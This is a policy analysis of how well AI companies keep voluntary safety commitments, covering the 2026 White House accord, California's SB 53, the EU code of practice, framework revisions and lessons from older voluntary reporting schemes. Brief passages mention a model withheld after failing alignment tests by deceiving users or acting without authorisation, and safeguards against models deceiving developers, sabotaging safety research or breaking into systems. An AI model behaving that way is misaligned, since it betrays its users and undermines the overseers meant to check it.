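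This is unusually good evidence of a company keeping to its safety standards, because doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI released no new flagship until GPT-6.2 Astra in November, while competitors were releasing models every few weeks. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

It is weaker evidence about the Seoul commitment, which applies when a company can't keep severe risks below its thresholds. A model can fail an alignment test without crossing any threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they didn't authorise. And outsiders can't tell from a cancelled release whether staff kept using the model. The new assessors might be able to find out, if their scope covers internal use.

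### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

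The accord had no dates at first, but on 3 December the companies agreed to five. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. For each date, the table adds the minimum that would arguably satisfy it and what would be more convincing.

| Deadline | Promise | Least that might count | More convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An existing team with a new task | Who leads it and whether it can delay a release |
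| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | The auditor's name, access and right to publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public statement with some dates | Milestones that an outsider can check |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | An internal document | The standards themselves, or the auditor's view of them |
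| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A serious attempt to hold one | The date of the meeting and what the committee concluded |

Only the roadmap clearly requires a public announcement. If a company has not named an auditor by New Year's Day, it may have missed the deadline or signed a contract without announcing it. An analyst should record the case as unknown until the company answers.

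The promise about the board is the least firm. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company whose committee doesn't meet until March could still claim to have kept the promise.

The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every date in the table before anyone has audited anything. Anthropic and OpenAI might argue that METR, which already works inside both companies, is their auditor. That argument would be reasonable if METR's terms let it examine the controls described in the accord, which are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. If the terms don't allow this, the companies would be relabelling an existing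 arrangement.

It will be easy to count kept promises in February, and the result will probably look good. But several of these companies already had safety teams in 2025, so a high score on the first promise would be little evidence of the accord's effect. An analyst could run a better test a year later by checking whether each company still had an auditor and whether that auditor had published anything.

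### Why the known cases don't give a breach rate

Cases like these don't show what share of their promises companies break, partly because nobody knows how many promises came due. OpenAI held back one model that failed its tests, but outsiders don't know how many models companies have released despite failed tests.

The cases that become public are also not typical. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's computing power because people who left the company talked to a journalist, and about Anthropic's classifier gap because Anthropic disclosed it. A safeguard that worked every day for eleven months would not have made the news, nor would a gap that nobody found.

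Counting known cases can even rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose two companies each have 100 duties in a year. The first breaches 5, and outsiders learn of 80% of those breaches, or four cases. The second breaches 20, but outsiders learn of only 10%, or two cases. The second company has four times as many breaches but half as many known cases. Anthropic appears often in this section partly because it publishes long risk reports and lets METR criticise them, so its number of known problems can't fairly be compared with that of a company that does neither.

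Inspectors with enough access could estimate how often a company breaches its commitments by checking a random sample. They would list every duty that came due in a year, such as each test the framework required, choose 30 at random and check the company's records for each. If all 30 were in order, the breach rate would probably be below 10%, since a company that failed one duty in ten would pass this check only about 4% of the time. The inspectors would have to build the list from the framework and the dates of the company's models, because a list from the company's own files could leave out tests that staff forgot to run.

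## What changed when laws began to require disclosure

Laws now require some of what AI companies used to promise voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Since 2 August, the European Commission has also been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. So far there is little evidence that companies kept their promises better in 2026, though they should have if they had let them slip because nobody could punish them.

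### What California requires

SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
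- review the framework at least once a year
- publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release, summarising its tests for catastrophic risk and their results
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months

Under the law, each company writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The law sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The legislature found that voluntary frameworks had become an industry practice, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient".

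The deadline for model reports is probably the biggest practical change, because neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set one. If a covered company now took 42 days to publish a report, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, it could face a penalty. A company may still redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

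Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

### How the EU code works

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the voluntary code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while other companies must do so by other means. Meta declined to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

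The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for more information than SB 53 does, but most of it goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not the public.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days of internal approval; public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce risk |
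| Review | At least yearly | At least every 12 months, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is failing |
| Changes | Public justification within 30 days | Changelog describing "how and why", in the copy for the AI Office |
| New model | Public report by release | Unredacted report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases |
| Model already on the market | New report if the company substantially modifies it | For the most capable models, an update at least every six months, with exceptions |
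| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

In its yearly EU review, a signatory must also record each time it did not follow its own framework, and why. These records are close to what an outsider would need to measure decay, but the code doesn't require companies to publish them.

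### Which companies the laws miss

Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories have signed the code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Five of the other eleven have published a safety framework (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia). A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act if it sells a sufficiently advanced model in Europe. But the experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers worldwide would have such models.

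By a strict count, eight Seoul signatories have no safety framework, and of these only IBM and Mistral have signed the code. If one of Mistral's models is advanced enough for the code to require a framework, the company may already have given a full one to the AI Office. It would then be complying with the code while still breaking its Seoul promise to publish a framework, and outsiders could not tell whether it had submitted one.

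SB 53's computing threshold leaves another gap, because a company that trains its models more efficiently can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations and not have to report on it. Outsiders often can't check whether a model crosses the threshold, because companies tend to keep their training compute secret. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

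### What companies did as the deadlines approached

Several companies published new documents shortly before a legal deadline. According to the dates in Zhu's archive, Anthropic issued the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI revised its framework on 30 December. In the five weeks before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, xAI, Naver and Anthropic all published new versions of their main frameworks. Naver hasn't signed the EU code, so its timing may be a coincidence.

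By September 2026, no company had published its first framework in response to the laws. Zhu still found the same twelve companies with frameworks. The new duties seem to have affected companies that already had a framework but not those that had ignored the Seoul deadline.

Companies also became more punctual in publishing reports on new models, but mostly during 2025, before the law required it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so Google and xAI may have been preparing for the law when they published reports on launch day in November. They had also just faced months of public criticism over late reports, which would explain the change equally well.

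### Unannounced changes before and after 2026

If the duty to justify changes made companies more open, they should have left fewer changes out of their accounts of each revision. Zhu compared revisions completed before 1 January 2026 with those completed afterwards. In the rates here, partially announced changes count as silent.

| | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All revisions with a published account | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |
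| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Anthropic and DeepMind together | 68 of 111 (61%) | 71 of 113 (63%) |

The silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%, mostly because the two figures cover different companies. Only Anthropic and DeepMind appear in both, and their combined rate barely changed because Anthropic's rose and DeepMind's fell. The samples are also small, with three revisions in the first and five in the second, so the rise doesn't show that the law made companies more secretive.

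The date also doesn't cleanly separate revisions made before the law from those made after it. DeepMind's September 2025 revision came after the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Anthropic's 2026 revision was a complete rewrite, while DeepMind's was a modest update, which alone could explain why one company's account omitted more. There is no good comparison group of similar companies that the laws don't affect.

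The figures are evidence against the strong claim that revisions quickly became easy to follow once companies had a duty to justify changes. A company can satisfy that duty without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes that the law require such a list. The AI Office already receives each new version from the code's signatories, so it could calculate their silent revision rates itself.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

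The first prominent complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks. In February 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

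OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that this model did not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

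OpenAI may be right about what it meant when it wrote the framework. But if a company can decide what its own rule means in a report on the model it is releasing, the legal duty to follow that rule is weak. The Midas Project had a stronger fallback argument, which was that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed this, since a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

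California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. No outcome appears to have become public by early December 2026. Outsiders can infer little from this, because the office may have dismissed the complaint or settled it privately, or may still be working on it.

xAI's June 2026 revision may be a clearer case. Zhu counted 44 material changes and had found no published explanation by September. If SB 53 covers xAI, as seems likely given its size, a justification was due by 30 July. xAI could argue that the changes weren't material to the framework as a whole, a term the law doesn't define, or it could have published a justification somewhere Zhu missed.

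The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and it can have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes private "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first tool, and says that in one important way nothing would change in August. No fine against a developer of advanced models appears to have become public since August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in its first months will determine whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

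Private talks between a regulator and a company may well work. An official who notices a missing test can get the company to run it sooner with a phone call than with a two-year legal case. But outsiders can't count the problems resolved this way, so they can't tell whether enforcement is succeeding or not happening at all.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the state's attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Both annual reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show a trend across the industry but not which company is getting worse.

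### Whether companies now aim for the legal minimum

The best argument that law helps keep companies to their commitments is that it prohibits the easiest ways to let them lapse. A covered company can't legally take down its framework quietly, publish a model report two months late or mislead people about whether it follows its own rules. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders rarely see the evidence.

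Companies have also added more commitments. By Zhu's counts, the six revisions completed in 2026 contain 121 new ones, compared with 52 in the previous six. Meta accounts for 57 of the 121, but the remaining 64 still exceed the earlier total. Of the changes to existing commitments, 72% weakened them, down slightly from 78%.

The opposing argument is that companies treat a legal minimum as a target. Microsoft's revised framework is the clearest example. The company cited regulatory obligations when it went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve. Both SB 53 and the EU code use a twelve-month interval, but Microsoft could have kept its six-month commitment under either.

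xAI's framework moved towards the EU code in a similar way. A month before the Commission could begin issuing fines, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of whether "each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. Those words are in the code too. The code also asks for measurable risk tiers, so xAI didn't have to give up the number to comply.

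SB 53 may discourage ambitious promises, because a company can be penalised for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a lenient one that covers the required topics. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2025. The final law requires companies only to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing their models.

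A company can limit its legal risk by keeping two documents. Anthropic maintains its Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording, separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance framework is legally binding, Anthropic can make stricter promises in the scaling policy without risking a fine, but the state can't hold it to them. Anthropic has since changed the risk thresholds in the compliance framework, but readers can't compare them with the withdrawn versions. SB 53 requires companies to publish a changed framework, but not to keep the old one available.

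## Voluntary reporting schemes that withered

AI companies' promises are too recent for anyone to know how well they will last, but several older schemes have declined. Yearly reports to the UN's register of arms sales fell by about two-thirds over two decades, mostly because countries with nothing to declare stopped filing. Participation in a US registry of greenhouse gas cuts held up for years, but few companies returned after the government tightened the rules and suspended reporting for more than three years. An alliance of banks with climate targets closed within a year of a US election.

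### The UN arms register

UN members set up the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, to reveal dangerous build-ups of weapons early. Since 1993 the UN has asked every member to report each year what it exported and imported in seven categories of major weapons, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. Reporting is voluntary. A country that traded none of these weapons can file a "nil return" to confirm it.

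The table's figures for 2001 and 2021 come from *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022). The others come from SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm that tracks the arms trade.

| Year of the transfers | Countries that reported |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | Over 100 every year |
| 2001 | 124 |
| 2015 | 44 |
| 2016 | 34 by the end of 2017 |
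| 2021 | 41 by the end of September 2022 |

*The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counted 40 reports for 2021 and warned that this would be the lowest total in the register's history. SIPRI had earlier counted only 34 for 2016, so late reports presumably raised that year's total above 40. But late filing can't explain a fall from 124 to 41.

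Most of the fall came from nil returns, the reports filed by countries with nothing to declare. According to Holtom and colleagues, these made up 59% of all reports in 2000 to 2003 but only 10% in 2020. If those shares also held in 2001 and 2021, nil returns fell from about 73 to about 4 and reports that listed weapons fell from about 51 to about 37, so nil returns account for roughly five-sixths of the drop.

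Losing those reports still does some harm, because without a nil return, a reader can't tell whether a country bought no tanks or bought fifty and didn't report them. By the end of 2017, none of the 53 African states and only two of the 15 in the Middle East had reported for 2016, and both regions have had many wars.

UN experts who reviewed the register in 2022 blamed staff shortages in national ministries, the growing number of other reports that countries must write, and the register's weak connection to many governments' main concerns, such as terrorism. The UN office that runs the register was also too small to follow up with every country. These causes would most affect countries with nothing to declare, since they gain the least from taking part.

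The UN was slow to recognise the decline. In 2003 a group of experts reported to it that the register had entered "a period of increased participation". In 2016 another group expressed "serious concern" at a decline that it dated to 2008, and drew up a questionnaire to find out why countries had stopped reporting.

### What the arms register still covers

The register is more useful than its participation rate suggests. The twenty largest exporters accounted for 98% of major arms transfers from 2012 to 2021. Half of the top exporters over the register's history reported for at least 27 of its first 30 years, often because their own laws require it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, cites an estimate that the register captures around 90% of the trade.

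The register still has gaps. Every tank sold from one country to another should appear in it twice, once as an export and once as an import. For 2012, exporters reported 760 tanks and importers only 446, according to Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014). Readers could therefore see, without any inspections, that reports were missing.

Some reports also lack detail. Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 but did not give their type, whereas Belarus specified that its four jets for Serbia were MiG-29s. Russia and China have always reported this way, but Holtom and colleagues note that France, Italy, Norway and Sweden, which used to be leaders in transparency, now publish less detail about their small arms exports.

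Countries that have joined the Arms Trade Treaty have a legal duty to file a similar yearly report. They have reported at a higher rate than UN members do to the register, but the treaty lets them make a report available only to other member governments. They have restricted a growing share of reports this way, from two of 54 in the first year to 20 of 64 for 2021. That left 44 public reports for 2021, hardly more than the voluntary register had.

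Governments can now have their Arms Trade Treaty report passed on to the UN register, which saves them from writing a second one. According to figures from the treaty's secretariat, 41 of the 2023 reports and 41 of the 2025 reports were passed on. The share rose from 51% to 59% because the total number of treaty reports fell from 81 to 70, though some late reports for 2025 may still arrive.

The register survives. The United Nations (2025) published that year's edition in July, at 157 pages.

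A related UN scheme, in which members can report their military spending each year, shows that this kind of decline can partly reverse. At the peak, 81 countries reported. SIPRI found that participation later ranged from 30 to 46 countries over five years. Then 62 countries reported their spending for 2022.

### The US greenhouse gas registry

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress told the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, to create a registry where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. People called it the 1605(b) programme, after the section of the act. Companies could gain good publicity by reporting, and they had some hope of receiving "early reduction credits" for past cuts if the government ever limited emissions.

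The Energy Information Administration published the yearly figures in *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases 2005* (2006). Direct cuts are those at sites the reporting organisation owns or leases.

| Year of the data | Organisations reporting | Projects reported | Direct cuts claimed (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 108 | 634 | 63 |
| 1995 | 142 | 960 | 88 |
| 1996 | 150 | 1,040 | 90 |
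| 1997 | 162 | 1,288 | 95 |
| 1998 | 207 | 1,549 | 148 |
| 1999 | 207 | 1,722 | 155 |
| 2000 | 236 | 2,089 | 211 |
| 2001 | 232 | 1,897 | 247 |
| 2002 | 234 | 2,055 | 265 |
| 2003 | 234 | 2,222 | 270 |
| 2004 | 232 | 2,185 | 277 |
| 2005 | 221 | 2,379 | 294 |

(The agency also gives 240 organisations for 2003 in another table.)

The number of participating organisations more than doubled by 2000, then fell by 6% from 2000 to 2005. Over those five years, the direct cuts they claimed rose by 39%.

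Most of the apparent decline in 2005 came from a difference in how the agency treated late reports. The 2004 total includes six organisations that filed late, but the agency accepted no late reports for 2005 because it was replacing the rules. The number of reports filed before each year's database closed fell from 226 to 221, a drop of 2% instead of 5%.

The number of reporters can also stay steady despite high turnover. The Energy Information Administration's *The Greenhouse Gas Volunteer* (2007), the registry's newsletter, reports that 425 organisations filed at least once. Almost half of them were therefore missing by the last year. Some had merged with other companies, and new reporters from industries such as textiles and car-making replaced those that left.

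### What the utilities reported and what they emitted

*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compares electric utilities' reports to the registry with data the utilities couldn't report selectively. Utilities also had to tell a federal regulator how much power they generated from each fuel, so Kim and Lyon could calculate each utility's actual emissions. Their sample covered 1995 to 2003 and included 98 investor-owned utilities, only some of which reported to the registry.

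Taken together, the utilities in the registry reported cuts while their emissions rose. The utilities that stayed out of the registry reduced their emissions.

The paper claims only that emissions rose for participants as a group, although an official summary of a talk by Lyon, in EPA's *Benefits of Environmental Information Disclosure* (2011), suggests that every participant's emissions rose. In an earlier version of the study, 323 of 550 reports (59%) came from utilities whose emissions had increased, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007).

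"The problem is not that companies are lying," Lyon said at the time. They were using the freedom that the rules gave them:

- A company could report on everything it did or on a single project.
- It could measure a cut against its past emissions or against what it thought it would have emitted otherwise.
- It could report a fall in emissions per unit of electricity instead of a fall in the total.
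- It could count cuts made elsewhere, such as those by its customers.

Suppose a utility emits 10 million tonnes a year. It opens a new coal plant that adds 2 million tonnes and refits an old plant to save half a million, so its emissions rise to 11.5 million tonnes. The registry's rules would let it report the half-million-tonne cut from the refit and omit the new plant, without stating anything false.

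Companies relied heavily on hypothetical baselines. Organisations of all kinds claimed 294 million tonnes of direct cuts for 2005, and they measured 285 million (97%) of those against an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

Measuring cuts this way has some merit, because a utility doesn't control how fast its region grows, and a more efficient plant is a real improvement even if rising demand cancels it out. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents the utilities, argued that reports didn't need to cover the whole company. The Department of Energy disagreed when it revised the rules, reasoning that a large company always has some project that lowers emissions, and that nobody can judge how much the project matters without knowing the company's total.

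Kim and Lyon also tested whether joining the registry changed what companies did. They matched participants with non-participants that had been about equally likely to join, based on factors such as size and fuel mix, and compared their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. Participation had no significant effect. This result is fairly convincing, because if managers who cared more about the climate had been more likely both to join and to cut emissions, the method would have made the registry look more effective than it was. But the study can't rule out a small effect. Only 25 utilities joined or left during the period, 22 of them in 2003, so it mostly compares different companies rather than the same company before and after joining.

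Kim and Lyon's explanation of why companies joined is less certain than their main comparison of reported and actual emissions, which appears in both the 2007 and 2011 versions of their paper. In the 2011 version, participants tended to be large companies under strong pressure from regulators but little from environmental groups. Kim and Lyon infer that environmental groups saw the registry as greenwash, so joining was riskier for a company's reputation where those groups were strong. In the 2007 version, however, participants were more likely to be in states where environmental groups had many members.

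The registry's reports were selective even while it was growing, so decline did not cause the selectivity. A careful check of each report would not have revealed the problem, since the individual claims could all be accurate. Kim and Lyon found it because they had a second set of figures that the utilities had to supply in full. Lyon worried most that reports like these could persuade a government that industry had already acted, and so delay regulation.

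### How the registry ended

The government tried to fix these problems with the Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), which required large emitters that wanted their cuts officially registered to report emissions for the whole company. The agency stopped accepting reports under the old rules in 2006 and planned to reopen in the winter of 2007. It needed a new form and new software, and did not reopen until 18 November 2009.

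By July 2010 only 52 organisations had enrolled and 34 had submitted data, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Survey* (2010). Those 34 were 15% of the number that had reported for 2005. Even this overstates participation, because three cement plants belonging to one company, CalPortland, are counted separately.

Some companies probably left because they now had to report honestly. But they had also gone more than three years without a form to fill in, long enough for the employees who used to fill it in to change jobs. The Environmental Protection Agency was also introducing compulsory reporting for large emitters, which made a voluntary report less useful. The figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

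The new software was also slow and full of bugs. In April 2011 the agency replaced it with 23 spreadsheets and opened a second round. Congress had just cut the agency's budget by 14%, as Legal Planet's *Another Victim of the Budget Deal* (2011) reported, and in May the agency suspended the registry. The Energy Information Administration's notice, *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program Suspended* (2011), said companies could still send in data but nobody would review it.

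More than four years earlier, the Energy Information Administration had decided to publish only a summary of the 2005 data instead of a full annual report, partly to save money. This was a warning sign, because the government was already doing less with the filings while companies were still submitting them in large numbers.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme, and members promised to bring their lending into line with the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak but has since ceased operations, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

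Large banks began to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) explains that some American lawmakers were alleging that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. More banks left after Trump took office in January. The departures spread from the United States to Canada and then further (ESG Dive, 2025). A sister scheme for asset managers suspended its work early in 2025, shortly after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left.

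The alliance responded by asking less of its members. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure of* (2025) reports that the alliance removed a requirement on all members in early 2025, and Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports that its new guidance in April gave banks more flexibility. HSBC and Barclays still left that summer, and the Dutch bank Triodos had left in April because the members had voted for weaker rules. Triodos's chief economist, Stegeman (2025), argued in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat* that voluntary commitments fail as soon as they begin to cost banks something. Triodos sells itself as an ethical bank, so it had its own reasons to leave publicly.

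In August 2025 the alliance paused its work while members voted on whether it should stop having members and only publish guidance. UNEP FI (2025), the UN body behind it, announced the vote. The alliance closed on 3 October, less than a year after the first large departures.

A bank that left did not necessarily drop its climate targets. All three big Singaporean banks said they would continue with their plans after the alliance closed. The closure is therefore good evidence that banks no longer wanted to belong to the alliance, but weaker evidence about how they lend. Outsiders did, however, lose the common rules that had made it easier to compare banks.

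### Which warning came first

| Scheme | First sign of trouble | What followed | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms register | Countries with nothing to declare stopped filing | Fewer reports from other countries, less detail from some exporters | Slow, over more than a decade |
| US greenhouse gas registry | Reports that left out total emissions, from early on | No full annual report for 2005, a long closure, few returning companies, suspension | Steady for years, then a steep drop |
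| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Large members left | Weaker rules, more departures, a vote to close | Under a year |

Late reports weren't the first sign of decline in any of the three schemes, although lateness is one of the easiest things to measure and much of the criticism of AI companies has been about it. All three schemes declined, so the table can't show how often the same signs appear in schemes that recover or last. For example, the UN's scheme for reporting military spending also lost about half its participants, but many later came back.

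Neither scheme weakened its rules before members began to leave. The banks' alliance relaxed its rules in response to departures, and the greenhouse gas registry lost most of its reporters after making its rules stricter. A voluntary scheme can lose members that find the rules a burden when it tightens them, and members that joined to stand out when it loosens them.

Slow attrition and sudden collapse need different kinds of monitoring. A yearly count will reveal attrition if somebody looks at it, especially if it separates empty reports from full ones, but it gives almost no warning of a collapse. In October 2024, the alliance was still close to its peak membership. The American election campaign and the threat of lawsuits, both outside the scheme, were better clues to the coming collapse.

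### How far the AI promises resemble these schemes

AI companies' promises involve far fewer participants. The arms register asks the UN's 193 members to report, the greenhouse gas registry had over 200 reporters, and the banks' alliance had nearly 150 members. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments and sixteen made the White House commitments. With so few companies, a missing report is easy to spot, and one journalist can contact them all. But one departure can matter much more. The arms register receives over 80 fewer reports a year than it once did, yet still covers most of the arms trade. If three particular AI companies stopped publishing system cards, the public would lose most of its information about the most capable models.

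The arms register is the closest match for the Hiroshima questionnaire. Both are annual, and both attract many participants with little to report. Most large developers filed again in the questionnaire's second round. If the small consultancies drop out of later rounds, the total number of filings could halve without changing what the public knows about dangerous models. It would be better to report the large developers' filing rate separately, as SIPRI and others distinguish the big arms exporters from everyone else.

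States and rival companies also have different reasons to stop reporting. A country that doesn't file a nil return saves a little staff time but gains no advantage over its neighbours. An AI company that publishes less can launch sooner and reveal less to its competitors. In this respect AI companies are more like the banks, which compete with each other and could each point to the last one that had left. Because several safety frameworks already make allowances for less careful rivals, one company's retreat could lead others to follow, much faster than states stopped reporting to the UN.

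Yet the change of government that broke up the banks' alliance had no such effect on AI companies. Most of the Seoul frameworks came out within weeks of Trump's inauguration, and system cards came out on time more often later in 2025. The most likely reason is that politicians threatened the banks over their membership, while nobody threatened AI companies for publishing safety policies. Antitrust law could still become a problem for some promises. A joint promise by several companies to hold back their models would look more like what the banks were accused of than a company publishing its own test results, which involves no agreement with competitors.

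In most cases, AI companies also have no alliance to resign from. When a bank left its alliance, the press reported it the same day. A company that has lost interest in the Seoul commitments can leave its framework online and stop updating it, so its withdrawal will have no identifiable date.

The greenhouse gas registry best shows what can go wrong with the contents of reports. AI companies choose many of their own tests, much as the utilities chose their own projects. A developer can truthfully report that its new filter blocks more attacks than the old one, even when the model behind it has become so much more capable that the overall danger has grown. Readers have no equivalent of the fuel records that Kim and Lyon used. Regulators and embedded evaluators see some information that the public doesn't, but none publishes a complete set of figures to compare with the system cards.

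An easier check could copy the arms register's double entries. Government institutes and companies could each publish a list of the models that the institutes tested before release. A test that appeared on only one list would need explaining, as do the 314 tanks that countries reported exporting in 2012 but no country reported importing.

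## Why some voluntary schemes last: comparative studies

The greenhouse gas registry kept its members for years with no measurable effect on their emissions, so a scheme can last without working. Studies of two other American programmes, one for chemical makers and one for electric utilities, found that members as a whole cut pollution no more than non-members. The UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme for companies of all kinds, has grown for most of its 25 years while expelling thousands of participants. These cases suggest that expulsion keeps companies reporting, but that changing what they do takes a credible threat from a regulator, probably combined with outside checks.

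### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year.

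The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the first large study of the programme's effect. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI safety frameworks are similar in that the companies write their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

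King and Lenox used a government database to which American factories must report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belong to the association. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit:

expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

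A facility's score is the standardised gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a positive score means it is dirtier than similar facilities. A company's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by size.

After adjusting for differences such as size and current emissions, members' scores improved by 0.045 a year less than non-members' scores. The gap is small, about 6% of the standard deviation of companies' scores, but over six years it would add up to about a third of a standard deviation.

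King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about two for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn activists' attention to the companies outside it.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Without figures for non-members, the association could easily have credited the programme with the decline.

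### How self-selection can mislead

Companies chose whether to join, and King and Lenox found that those that did were already larger, better known and dirtier than similar companies. Dirty companies may improve quickly because they haven't yet made the cheapest changes, which would make the programme look more effective than it was. But a company might also join because it expects to have trouble cutting pollution and wants protection from criticism, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

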